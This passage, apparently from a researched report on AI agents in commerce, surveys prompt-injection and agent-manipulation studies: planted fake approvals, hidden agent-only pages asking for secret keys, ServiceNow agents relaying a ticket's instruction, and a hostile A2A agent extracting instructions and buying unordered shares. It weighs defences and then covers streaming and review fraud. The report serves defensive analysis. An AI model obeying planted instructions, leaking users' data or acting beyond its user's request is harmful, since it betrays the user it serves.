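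| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 0.0% | 25.0% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 20 fraud tasks, where 95.0% would be 19 tasks and 25.0% would be five. That is a small sample. The percentages also measure success across different tasks, not repeated tries at the same one. They can't go into the retry formula, because a model that refuses 15 particular requests may refuse them every time.

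The choice of attacks also favoured some models over others. Chen and colleagues kept attacks that had worked on GPT-5.1, so it isn't surprising that they also worked well on its successors. An attacker who had spent the same effort on Claude might have done better against it. Still, resistance to attacks didn't seem to make models much worse at ordinary service. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code completed 91.4% of the legitimate customer-service tasks, and GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's software completed 91.3%.

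GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model tested, scored 50.0% across all six categories in OpenClaw, compared with 61.4% for GPT-5.2 in the same software. Lower is better here, so this is an improvement, but not one that a shop could rely on to protect its money.

### Why refunds are hard to judge

Customer-service chatbots are meant to handle refund requests, but an honest customer and a dishonest one may send the same sentence, and the chatbot answers both with the same tool. The difference lies in facts outside the message, such as the delivery date, the amount and whether the shop has already paid the refund. A request to cancel 50 strangers' orders is easier to judge, because it is clearly harmful and a model can refuse it without looking anything up.

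The models were also weakest as employees when checking those facts against a policy. In the legitimate return and refund tasks, the system had to compare totals with limits of $750 per item and $1,500 per order, and pass larger cases to a manager. Success rates ranged from 58% to 87%. A chatbot that misapplies the limits for honest customers will probably do the same for dishonest ones.

In one of the study's examples of this mistake, a customer asks for a small credit because an order is late. The shop's guidelines cap such credits at $100 per incident, but an attacker has planted fake manager approvals for $300 in the order record. Gemini 3 Pro reads them and grants $325, while Claude Opus 4.6 refuses and applies the cap.

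The test assumes that the attacker can write in the shop's records. One of the planted notes appeared under the back office's name, which an ordinary customer couldn't easily arrange. The other was in a field for customer notes, which is more realistic. But the $100 cap existed only as a guideline that the model could look up, and the credit tool accepted $325. If the tool had enforced the cap, the forged approval would not have worked, whichever model read it.

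Software can enforce a maximum amount or a deadline more easily than it can tell whether a customer's story is true. A customer who claims that a vase arrived broken may be lying, and the order record won't show it. The shop can ask for a photograph or have an employee review expensive claims. For cheap items, it may be better to give the refund and count the refunds on each account, as shops did before chatbots.

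Under optimised direct attacks, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 told the customer about invented policies in every test. One attack aimed to make the chatbot confirm a 90-day refund window that didn't exist, much like the 90 days in Moffatt's case against Air Canada. A customer who tricks a chatbot into such a statement hasn't reasonably relied on it. But another customer, or that customer's agent, might get the same answer by asking an innocent question, and the operator would then have a much weaker defence.

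### Haggling and cheating

When a customer's agent bargains with a company's chatbot, one side may do better because it bargains better. Suppose a dealer would sell a car for $16,000 or more and a buyer would pay up to $18,000. Both gain from any price in between, and how they divide the $2,000 depends on their patience, information and alternatives. A buyer's agent that reveals the $18,000 limit early has bargained badly, but the dealer has not cheated the buyer.

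Manipulation means getting a concession through a false claim or an instruction that the other side's model wrongly obeys. As the cases already described show, the final price alone is not enough to detect it.

| Case | Would the company have agreed to the price? | Did the customer deceive or instruct the other side? |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay and Comcast, $10 a month off | Yes, a representative offered it | Yes, by exaggerating outages |
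| Chevrolet Trax for $17,300 | Unclear; the dealer honoured none of the offers | Yes, by posing as a manager |
| Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 | No | Yes, by dictating the chatbot's answers |
| BMW X3 for C$27,162.79 | No, it wanted to pay C$20,000 at most | No |

A price floor in the software would have stopped the one-dollar Tahoe, and a ceiling would have stopped the BMW offer. Neither limit would detect exaggerated outages, because Comcast was willing to give the discount they produced. The program was dishonest only in exaggerating the outages, since its threat of legal action was ordinary bargaining.

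A user may be held responsible for an agent's lies, even without having asked for them. Courts are still working out such questions, but according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026), the federal Ninth Circuit has held the person directing an agent responsible for its access to a password-protected website.

Retries give an agent an advantage in bargaining even when it tells the truth. Imagine a chatbot that may offer any discount up to 10%, and whose offers are spread evenly over that range. A customer who asks once gets 5% on average. If an agent starts n separate conversations and takes the best offer, its average discount is

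10% × n / (n + 1).

With nine conversations that is 9%, and with 99 it is 9.9%. The chatbot stays within its limits every time, but the dealer's maximum discount becomes its usual one. Customers who haggle in person, or whose agents accept the first offer as DoNotPay's program did, pay more for the same car.

The dealer can prevent this by making one offer per customer and storing it, so that a new conversation returns the same price. That works if the dealer can recognise a returning customer. If not, the dealer could draw the discount from a narrower range, say 4% to 6%. The average for a single conversation would still be 5%, but an agent that held 99 conversations and took the best offer would get just under 6%.

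## When the chatbot's reply misleads or attacks the caller

When an agent haggles with a dealer's chatbot, the agent's software puts each of the chatbot's replies into the prompt of the agent's own model, next to the user's request and any private data the agent has looked up. If a reply contains an instruction as well as an offer, the model may follow the instruction.

A conventional program that calls an API is much harder to attack this way. Suppose it requests a delivery date from a parcel carrier. The program checks one field for a date and reports an error if it finds anything else. A written request for the customer's date of birth would fail that check, and the program has no code for answering it anyway. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that traditional distributed systems rarely interpret text from another machine as new policy.

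A language model has no such check, because only markers in the text separate the reply from the model's instructions, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). An API's reply can have the same weakness if a model reads it and one field holds free text, such as a driver's note.

Agents can't ignore every instruction in a reply, because legitimate replies often contain instructions too. A shop's chatbot may tell a customer returning a broken vase to print a label or send a photograph of the damage, and an agent that ignored these instructions couldn't complete the return.

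### A question about a parcel

Suppose Ana Silva asks her agent when order 4471 will arrive. The agent can also read her email and calendar, because she uses it for other errands.

| What happens | Could the agent have stopped here? |
|---|---|
| The agent gives the order number, and the chatbot asks for a postcode | No, the chatbot needs it to find the parcel |
| The chatbot answers that the parcel will come on Thursday or Friday | Yes, Ana has her answer |
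| The chatbot adds that standard procedure requires the recipient's appointments for both days | Yes, by offering only "after 5 p.m." |
| The agent opens the calendar and finds a visit to a clinic | Yes, if its software had shown it only free and busy times |
| The agent sends both days' entries, including the clinic's name | Yes, if its software had shown Ana the message first |
| The agent tells Ana that the parcel will come on Thursday or Friday | No, the data has gone |

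After the conversation had produced something useful, the chatbot made a request that sounded like part of the agent's job. It never told the agent to ignore its instructions, and Ana saw only a correct answer.

The same request could come from a hostile operator, such as a fraudster running a fake delivery site, or from an honest carrier whose chatbot has read planted text, perhaps in a delivery note. Kaya and colleagues found that chatbots at 13 shops were already repeating details from strangers' reviews. The chatbot could also be wrong, as Air Canada's was. It might have confused a parcel with a furniture delivery that needs an appointment.

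Ana's agent might receive the same words in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Checking the site's identity would expose the fake carrier but not the planted text, because the real carrier's chatbot sent that text. Comparing the reply with the carrier's published rules would often catch a mistake. Ana would have been safe in every case if the agent had never had access to the appointments.

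### How much agents disclose

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) simulated conversations of this kind. An assistant planned a trip, a house purchase or insurance for one of 12 invented users, whose emails, medical history and finances it could read. It dealt with a service provider's agent that tried to extract private data (611 attacks) or to get the assistant to act against the user's wishes (253 attacks), for example by cancelling appointments, sending harmful emails or choosing overpriced extras.

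The results for travel planning were:

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Other attacks that succeeded | Share of the plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% | 83.1% |

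The last column comes from the runs with privacy attacks. Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. That is broadly true, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed nearly as much of the plan as GPT-5 and resisted far more of the attacks, so an assistant can be useful without leaking as much as GPT-5 did.

Attacks worked best when the requests fitted the subject of the conversation. In the insurance conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 gave away unneeded details in 94% of attacks on data relevant to the task, where a summary would have been enough. Attacks on data unrelated to insurance succeeded 58% of the time. Attacks on health data succeeded 96% of the time in insurance conversations and 50% in real estate ones.

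The provider's agent was hostile in all of these attacks, so the percentages don't measure how often a real company's chatbot would take too much. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Gomaa and colleagues gave the assistants no way to check a claim or ask the user.

Some disclosures are harmless until someone combines them. In an experiment in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), several students' agents each asked a professor's agent about one weekday. In every run, the professor's agent gave the professor's availability and named the calendar events, so an adversary could combine the answers to reconstruct the whole week. An agent that judges each request separately might not detect the problem.

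Making agents more suspicious of each other can reduce the number of tasks they complete. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that raising the level of trust between agents increased both task completion and unnecessary disclosure of information.

### Pages that only agents see

A website can often recognise an agent, because common automation software leaves traces and some AI companies publish instructions for identifying theirs. The site can then send the agent a different page from the one people see. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) calls this a "parallel-poisoned web".

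Zychlinski, who works at the software company JFrog, built an internal site that showed people a page of technical documentation but showed agents a request to authenticate with a secret key stored on the user's computer. Zychlinski sent the coding tool Cursor to the site with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the attack succeeded with all three.

That is a very small test of one site and one tool, and Zychlinski doesn't give the number of runs. The test also didn't include a version in which everyone saw the same page, so it doesn't show that hiding the request made the agents more likely to obey. Hiding it mainly makes the attack harder to discover.

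A chatbot's operator could do the same with replies. If Ana complained, an investigator might open the chat window, type the same question and get a proper answer. The best evidence would be the agent's record of the conversation, if its developer had kept one.

Zychlinski suggests that agents vary their technical traces to blend in with human visitors. This could protect them from a hostile site, but it would also hide them from an honest operator with good reasons to treat agents differently.

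### Instructions passed between agents

Aaron Costello, who found the BodySnatcher flaw, also showed that one ServiceNow agent could pass a stranger's instruction to another. The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding in November 2025. According to AppOmni, Costello set up a user who could create support tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. The user's ticket contained an instruction for any agent that read it to copy a confidential ticket into the user's own, with help from other agents if necessary.

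An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the user's ticket. That agent could only read tickets, so it recruited a second agent that could change them, and the confidential text appeared in the user's own ticket. In other tests, Costello got the agents to make a user an administrator.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the attack. The attack relied on default settings that grouped agents on the same channel into one team and let them find each other. Both agents worked with the administrator's permissions, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow told Costello that this behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. AppOmni, which sells a product for monitoring such agents, doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the demonstration shows only that the defaults allowed the attack.

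A hostile agent can adapt its messages to what the other agent does, whereas the text of a planted ticket is fixed. Unit 42 demonstrated this in October 2025 with a financial assistant and a malicious research assistant. The two communicated through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for conversations between agents from different organisations.

The financial assistant asked for news about the AI market. Before answering, the research assistant asked a series of questions that seemed harmless, and the financial assistant revealed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. The log has 17 entries between the request and the news. In a second demonstration, the financial assistant bought ten shares that its user hadn't ordered. In a normal chat window, the user would have seen only a summary of the news.

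Unit 42 built both agents itself, reported no success rate and had not seen the attack used in practice. Reports from real software are also scarce. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, sorted 470 security advisories about OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and found one about communication between agents and 11 about the text that the model reads. They say the first count is low because communication between agents is new. Advisories also tend to describe faults that a developer can fix in code, so they may leave out cases where an agent was only persuaded to do something harmful.

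### Whether models trust other agents more than people

Unit 42 warns that agents often trust other agents by default. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether 18 models would run malicious software. All 18 did so when another agent passed on the command, compared with 17 when a user gave it directly and 15 when it was hidden in a document.

The totals for agents and users therefore differ by only one model. Lupinacci and colleagues also counted a model as vulnerable if it gave in once in up to 18 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of giving in each time would have an 85% chance of failing that test, so the totals could be close even if models gave in much more often to agents than to users, or the reverse. The agent that received the command also had only one job, to carry out the other agent's instructions. It may have obeyed because of that role,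 and might have treated a stranger's agent differently.

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) found no general preference among language models for answers from other models. They gave four models yes-or-no questions, along with answers supposedly from friends, human experts or other language models. When nine experts all gave the wrong answer to a reading question, the models agreed with them 36.5% of the time. When the wrong answers came from nine language models, the figure was 16.0%, and friends had about the same influence. The models got roughly 11% of these questions wrong with no advice, so the wrong answers from nine language models made little difference.

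In a further test, a person and a language model gave conflicting answers to the model being tested. When the tested model then changed its original answer on a reading question, it sided with a human expert 91% of the time but with a friend only 40% of the time. These experiments measure belief in an answer, not obedience to a request, but they suggest that claimed expertise matters more than whether the speaker is human. A hostile chatbot can easily claim to be passing on a specialist's advice.

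Where an instruction appears also affects whether an agent follows it. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted the same text in different places. An agent running GPT-5.4 followed it 2.6 times as often when it appeared in documentation or a to-do list as when it appeared in a code or data file. A support chatbot's reply is probably closer to documentation, since people consult it to find out what to do. Guo and colleagues also found that when agents didn't follow the instructions, they usually ignored them without explicitly rejecting them. So a user might never learn that a site had tried to instruct the agent.

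### Marking the reply as untrusted

The agent's developer can label a chatbot's reply as outside text and use a model that its provider has trained to give such text less authority. These measures add almost nothing to the cost of a conversation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that they reduce prompt injection but don't eliminate it, and that most of the tests were run on models alone rather than on deployed agents.

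Even when a label identifies the source of a request, the agent still has to decide whether to grant it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails for *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026). The emails in each pair differed in one clause, and one of them claimed authority the user hadn't granted, for example by saying that company policy allowed the assistant to reply. Two filters designed to catch prompt injection scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

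They then told Llama 3.3 only to summarise the emails. It sent an unauthorised reply to 54% of the emails with the false claim and 50% of those without it. SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, replied to 88% and 85% respectively. The false claim made little difference for either model, and both mostly failed to keep to the user's request for a summary. In another experiment, attacks on an email assistant succeeded less than 1% of the time with fixed text, but 96.7% of the time when the attacker could keep revising the circumstances described in the text.

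Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed rule can solve this. An attacker can always make up a claim that would justify the request if true, such as "your user has already approved this". An agent that rejects all such claims will reject some true ones. But the argument depends on the agent being unable to verify the claim. Ana's agent can ask Ana what she approved, though it may have no way to check what a carrier says about its internal procedures.

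### Turning the reply into fixed fields

Another approach restores the separation that a conventional API provides. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a separate model converts each incoming message into a list of fields, such as a price or a star rating. Ordinary code then deletes any field that isn't on an approved list and any value of the wrong type. The code also replaces names with labels like "hotel_3", in case someone has hidden an instruction in a hotel's name. The conversion model may be fooled, but the code will still reject any output that breaks these rules.

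They combined this with a second barrier, which reduces the detail in the user's data before the assistant sees it. A home address becomes "the Paris area", for instance. On the *ConVerse* attacks against GPT-5 in travel planning, the two barriers had these effects:

| Protection | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Other attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Less detailed user data | 29.3% | 30.8% |
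| Fixed fields for replies | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The difference between 1.1% and 3.3% is probably due to chance, since those rates match one and three successes in 92 attacks. With both barriers, GPT-5 still completed over 95% of the plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 90.5% to 86.7% in the privacy tests.

Someone has to define the fields for each subject, and these three subjects needed between 112 and 217 of them. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model define them from sample conversations, but they acknowledge that the method can't work for an agent that must read arbitrary web pages. Each message also requires an extra run of a model. In Ana's case, the request for her appointments would disappear because no field matches it. A useful message that the driver had left the parcel with a neighbour would also disappear, unless someone had included a field for that.

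Fixed fields also don't prevent false information. If a chatbot gives Friday as the delivery date for a lost parcel, the date passes every check.

### Withholding data

An agent can't disclose data it doesn't have. Ana's agent needs only an order number and a postcode to ask about a parcel, so its software could hide her calendar during that errand without affecting the result. Many errands do require private data, however. A carrier needs the exact address to redirect a parcel, and an insurer may need to know about an illness. The barrier for user data relied on rules ranging from 54 lines for insurance to 203 for real estate. With that barrier as its only protection, GPT-5 still disclosed private data in 29% of attacks.

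Giving less detail wouldn't fully protect the professor either. If the agent shared only free and busy times, the event names would stay hidden, but someone could still piece together the professor's week from five separate answers. To prevent that, the agent would have to track what it had already told everyone, including callers who appeared unconnected.

Developers can also isolate outside text from the part of the agent that holds private data. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* considers this effective but notes that it limits how well an agent can combine information from different sources. For example, the agent may be unable to compare a delivery window with its user's calendar.

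Unit 42 recommends ending a conversation that drifts from the original request. That might have stopped the share purchase, since buying shares has little to do with summarising news. It would be weaker against the attacks in *ConVerse*, where the requests closest to the subject succeeded most often.

### Asking the user

AppOmni recommends that a person approve each change an agent makes to a record and each email it sends. Like Rosenberg and Jennings, Unit 42 would keep the approval request outside the model, in a fixed part of the app or in a phone notification. Otherwise the user might approve an action based on a misleading description written by a model that has already been deceived.

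Developers may also define too narrowly which actions need approval, for example by leaving out replies that send private data. An app that asks before every purchase would have prevented the unauthorised trade, but not the leak in Unit 42's first demonstration, where the financial assistant only answered questions.

All of these protections slow the agent down. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that stronger defences consistently took more time and computing. Approval also takes the user's time. Ana might check one message about a parcel, but planning a house purchase could involve dozens, and after approving 20 harmless ones she is unlikely to read the next one carefully. Once she has agreed to share certain data, such as the order number and postcode, the software could instead send messages containing only that data without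 asking, and ask her about any others.

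## Fake plays and fake reviews submitted by programs

Some buttons and forms on websites don't return an answer. When a listener presses play, a shopper leaves four stars or a witness fills in a form for the police, the site adds the entry to a count or a queue. These plays, ratings and reports are signals, which have value because others presume that a person submitted them. Payments often depend on these counts. Music services, for example, pool their royalties and divide them according to what the law firm Venable (2026) calls "usage signals".

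A program can submit fake plays and reviews as easily as it can type into a chat window. A play button, like a chat window, is code in a web page that sends a request to a server, which then adds one to a total. But the sender gains much less from each request. A single message to a chatbot can be worth something to its sender, because the chatbot composes an answer at its operator's expense and may issue a refund. A single fake play earns a fraction of a cent, and a single fake review may change nobody's mind. Fakers therefore need many of them, and they profit only later, when someone pays out or buys something because of the total.

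The total number of plays is supposed to measure people's interest, which isn't quite the same as the number of people who press play. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the indictment in a large case of fake plays, quotes the terms of a distributor, a company that places musicians' work on streaming services. The terms forbid plays created "by human or non-human means" that don't represent real consumers listening. People paid to press play all day would break that rule, but a smart speaker that starts a song because someone asked for it presumably would not.

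### Half a cent a play

From 2017 to 2024, Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, used programs to play songs he owned. He registered thousands of accounts under invented names on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music, and at times had as many as 10,000 active. He usually chose family plans because they cost less per user. The accounts ran in browser tabs on rented cloud computers. Smith typically used the same web players as everyone else, with a small script to keep the music playing, so he didn't have to break into anything.

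On 20 October 2017 Smith emailed himself an estimate of what the operation could earn:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 52 cloud accounts × 20 | 1,040 |
| Plays a day | 1,040 × 636 | 661,440 |
| Royalties a day | 661,440 × $0.005 | $3,307.20 |
| Royalties a month | $3,307.20 × 30 | $99,216 |
| Royalties a year | $3,307.20 × 365 | $1,207,128 |

The sums are right, and they mean each account would have started a new song every two minutes and 16 seconds, day and night, and earned about $95 a month. An ordinary individual subscription cost about $10 a month at the time. Smith could make that margin because the services charged a flat fee for unlimited listening, which works only if customers listen for a limited part of the day.

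In February 2024 Smith boasted of over four billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019, which is about 0.3 cents a play, less than the half cent assumed earlier. He made up for the lower rate with volume. Prosecutors counted 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). At 636 plays per account per day, that would take about 4,200 accounts, which is plausible because he sometimes had 10,000.

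Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) compares Smith's plays that month with the 9.3 million plays of Taylor Swift's whole catalogue. Both figures cover only family plans on YouTube Music, so they don't show that Smith's tracks had more plays than Swift's overall.

### Why the plays needed so many songs

Smith made his estimate in 2017, a year before the AI-generated songs that made the case famous. He began with a small catalogue of his own, which soon had too few songs for the number of plays. The table divides his estimated 661,440 daily plays among catalogues of different sizes.

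| Songs in the catalogue | Plays per song per day |
|---|---|
| 50 | 13,229 |
| 10,000 | 66 |
| 200,000 | 3 |

An unknown song with 13,000 plays every day looks suspicious, and one with three plays doesn't. Smith understood this well. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote in May 2019. (The indictment makes the same point with a billion plays spread over tens of thousands of songs, and concludes that each would get "a couple". Each would in fact get more than 10,000, though over several years even that is only a handful a day.)

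Smith first borrowed a music publicist's catalogue, then tried selling fake plays to other musicians. Neither gave him enough songs. In 2018 he began working with the chief executive of an AI music company, which later agreed to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. At the minimum fee, a song cost between 20 cents and $2. The executive described the product to Smith as "instant music". The songs arrived with random letters and numbers as file names, so Smith generated titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and artist names such as "Calm Baseball".

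No one was meant to hear the songs, so their quality didn't matter as long as they passed as the work of many different musicians. By June 2019 Smith was reporting about $110,000 a month and asking for another 10,000 songs so he could "spread this out more".

Spreading the plays defeated checks on individual songs, but the royalties still went to Smith. An organisation that added them up would have seen a total that very few real musicians reach. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that collects songwriters' royalties from US streaming, stopped paying Smith in March or April 2023 and confronted him. His representatives replied that he wrote all the music himself and had legitimate promoters.

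Smith had received earlier warnings. A distributor flagged one of his songs in March 2018, and that October it told him it planned to remove his releases after several services reported abuse. In March 2019 a streaming service also concluded that there was abuse and withheld money. Smith denied everything each time. Novaknown argues that the October warning taught Smith how to avoid the next one. That may be so, but Smith wrote on 4 October that he needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams", and the indictment dates the warning only to "in or about" that month, so he may have had the idea before the warning.

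### Who lost the money

A streaming service generally doesn't pay a fixed price per play. It sets aside a percentage of its revenue and divides that pool in proportion to plays. If the pool is R, all songs together have N plays and one artist has a of them, the artist receives

R × a / N.

When someone adds f fake plays to N existing plays, the divisor becomes N + f, and every honest artist loses the same fraction of their income, f / (N + f).

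Suppose the pool is $1 million and there are 200 million real plays, so each earns half a cent. Ten million fake plays reduce that to 0.476 cents. The service still pays out $1 million, but the faker collects $47,619 of it. An artist with a million plays gets $4,762 instead of $5,000, and one with 10,000 plays loses $2.38.

In this example, the streaming service is best placed to notice the fake plays but loses nothing directly. It collects subscription fees from the false accounts and puts some of that money into the royalty pool. Smith moved $1.3 million of his royalties to the company that issued the debit cards for those subscriptions. A service still has reasons to act, since record labels can complain or take their music elsewhere, but it doesn't get a bill like the one an operator receives when programs flood its chatbot with requests.

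The US system has two such pools, one for songwriters and one for those who record the songs, and Smith took money from both.

Smith's lawyers called the money "a drop in an ocean" and argued that no single artist or songwriter had suffered meaningful harm. Judge John Koeltl answered, "The victims are the artists." Each loss was small, but thousands of them add up to the full amount Smith took.

On 19 March 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on 6 October Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for nearly four years. The indictment had also charged him with wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money.

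Accounts of the case give different sums. The indictment alleged more than $10 million, Smith had boasted of $12 million, and in his plea he agreed to give up $8,091,843.64. The last figure is the safest to cite because both sides accepted it.

Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, calls this the first US conviction of its kind. Denmark had already convicted a streaming fraudster, and its High Court increased the sentence on appeal. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the American court that a "perceived lack of a legal risk" encourages people to commit streaming fraud. One prison sentence may not change that perception much, because Smith collected money for about six years after the first warning.

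### What Deezer has counted

Smith needed a contract with an AI company to get his songs. People can now generate songs with cheap public tools, and the French streaming service Deezer has published how many AI-generated songs it receives.

| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of new uploads |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 20,000 | 18% |
| January 2026 | About 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | Almost 75,000 | 44% |
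| June 2026 | About 90,000 | Over half on the busiest days |

The first row comes from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, and the second from Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. The April 2026 figures are in Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). In July, headlines such as Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* gave the last figure without its condition. The condition appears in a Hungarian report, PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

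Uploads other than AI-generated tracks came to about 91,000 a day in April 2025, 94,000 in January 2026 and 95,000 in April 2026, based on the daily number of AI-generated tracks and their share of all uploads. People seem to be uploading about as much of their own music as before, with the AI-generated tracks added on top.

AI-generated music accounts for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company classed up to 85% of those streams as fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of all streams. Deezer doesn't pay royalties on streams it classes as fraudulent.

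Although 85% of the plays of AI-generated music were fake, at least two thirds of all fake plays went to music that Deezer had not identified as AI-generated. If AI-generated music accounts for 1% to 3% of all streams, its fake plays make up 0.85% to 2.55% of all streams. That is between a tenth and a third of the 8% that Deezer considers fraudulent.

Deezer uses one of its own systems to identify AI-generated tracks and another to identify fraudulent plays. Any fake play that the second system misses counts as real. Deezer also keeps AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations, and had excluded more than 42 million by October 2026 (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). These tracks get few real plays because listeners rarely come across them by chance, so bots account for a larger share of the total. On a service that recommended AI-generated music freely, the share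 could be much lower than 85% even with the same number of bots.

This is hard to compare with other services because each one detects fraud differently. France's national music centre, the CNM, gathered figures from Spotify, Deezer and Qobuz for 2021 and found that 1% to 3% of French streams were fraudulent. Deezer's later figure of 8% could reflect more fraud or better detection.

Some people listen to AI-generated music, often without knowing it. In a survey by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated tracks in their playlists. According to Deezer's internal data, 57% of people have at least one (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). When someone adds such a song to a playlist and enjoys it, the play is as real as any other, because a person chose to listen even though a machine made the song.

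In July 2026 Deezer said it would delete AI-generated tracks that people had used for fraud, along with those nobody had played for at least six months. Deleting the tracks used for fraud would have done little to stop Smith, because his supplier sent him thousands of new songs a week. A service has to withhold royalties to stop someone like him.

### Reviews written by machine

A fake review takes writing as well as a click, and for years the writing was the expensive part. A seller who wanted 500 reviews had to find people to write them and hope the reviews didn't all sound the same. In 2017, University of Chicago researchers trained a small neural network to write restaurant reviews that readers could not reliably tell from real ones (*Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*). Anyone who can type a request can now generate such reviews with a language model.

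In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Meng, Harvey and colleagues asked people to sort real product reviews from machine-written ones. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. Language models given the same task did no better, and sometimes worse.

Two companies that sell detection services have estimated what share of reviews are machine-written. The Transparency Company examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services in 2024. It judged nearly 14% likely to be fake and was highly confident that 2.3 million, or about 3%, were partly or entirely machine-written. In 2025 Pangram checked nearly 30,000 reviews of best-selling Amazon products and also classed 3% as machine-written. Of the reviews it classed as machine-written, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the others.

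The two estimates of 3% cover different markets and use different methods, so their agreement may be a coincidence. But The Transparency Company's figures suggest that less than a quarter of the fake reviews were machine-written, even if every machine-written review was fake, so much of the cheating didn't depend on AI, as with music.

A detector's error rate matters a great deal when machine-written reviews are this rare. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human reviews, it will flag nearly 300 in a sample of 30,000, a third of the roughly 900 that Pangram found. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will flag about three. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested several detectors and found that Pangram's error rates were close to zero even on very short passages, while an open-source detector did far worse. So 3% is probably an accurate estimate of the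 share of machine-written reviews in Pangram's sample.

The number of machine-written reviews is a poor measure of the number of fake ones. Someone who bought a kettle may ask a chatbot to turn a few brief complaints into a paragraph, perhaps because English is their second language. About 93% of the machine-written reviews in Pangram's sample carried Amazon's mark for a verified purchase. That is consistent with honest customers who wanted help with the writing, but also with sellers who reimburse people for buying the product and praising it. No detector that looks only at the text can separate the two, because the text doesn't show whether its claims about the product are true.

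### The US rule on fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) avoids this problem by focusing on whether the review is true. Its rule on consumer reviews, in force since October 2024, forbids businesses to write, sell or buy reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product. The rule treats machine-written reviews the same as any others, so customers can still use a chatbot to polish a real opinion. A business that pays a student to invent a review breaks the rule even if no machine is involved. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation.

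The rule applies to the businesses behind the reviews, not to sites that merely host them. It also bans buying and selling fake signs of social media influence, such as bot-generated followers and views, when the buyer wants them for a commercial purpose. That ban wouldn't fit Smith's case well, because he wanted royalties rather than the appearance of popularity.

Enforcement has been gentler than the penalties suggest. In December 2025, 14 months after the rule took effect, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations. The same month it withdrew an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate reviews. The FTC had complained in 2024 that the tool filled reviews with specific details the user had not supplied, and that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. After a change of government, the commission decided that the complaint had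 not shown a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

Both sides of the Rytr decision have a reasonable argument. A company that sells a writing tool doesn't know whether its customer has used the product under review, and many honest people want help writing reviews. But details that the tool invents don't come from anyone's experience, whoever asked for the review, and a subscriber who generates 10,000 reviews is unlikely to have bought 10,000 things. A limit on reviews per subscriber would have caught such bulk use without anyone having to read the reviews.

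### Reviews aimed at shopping agents

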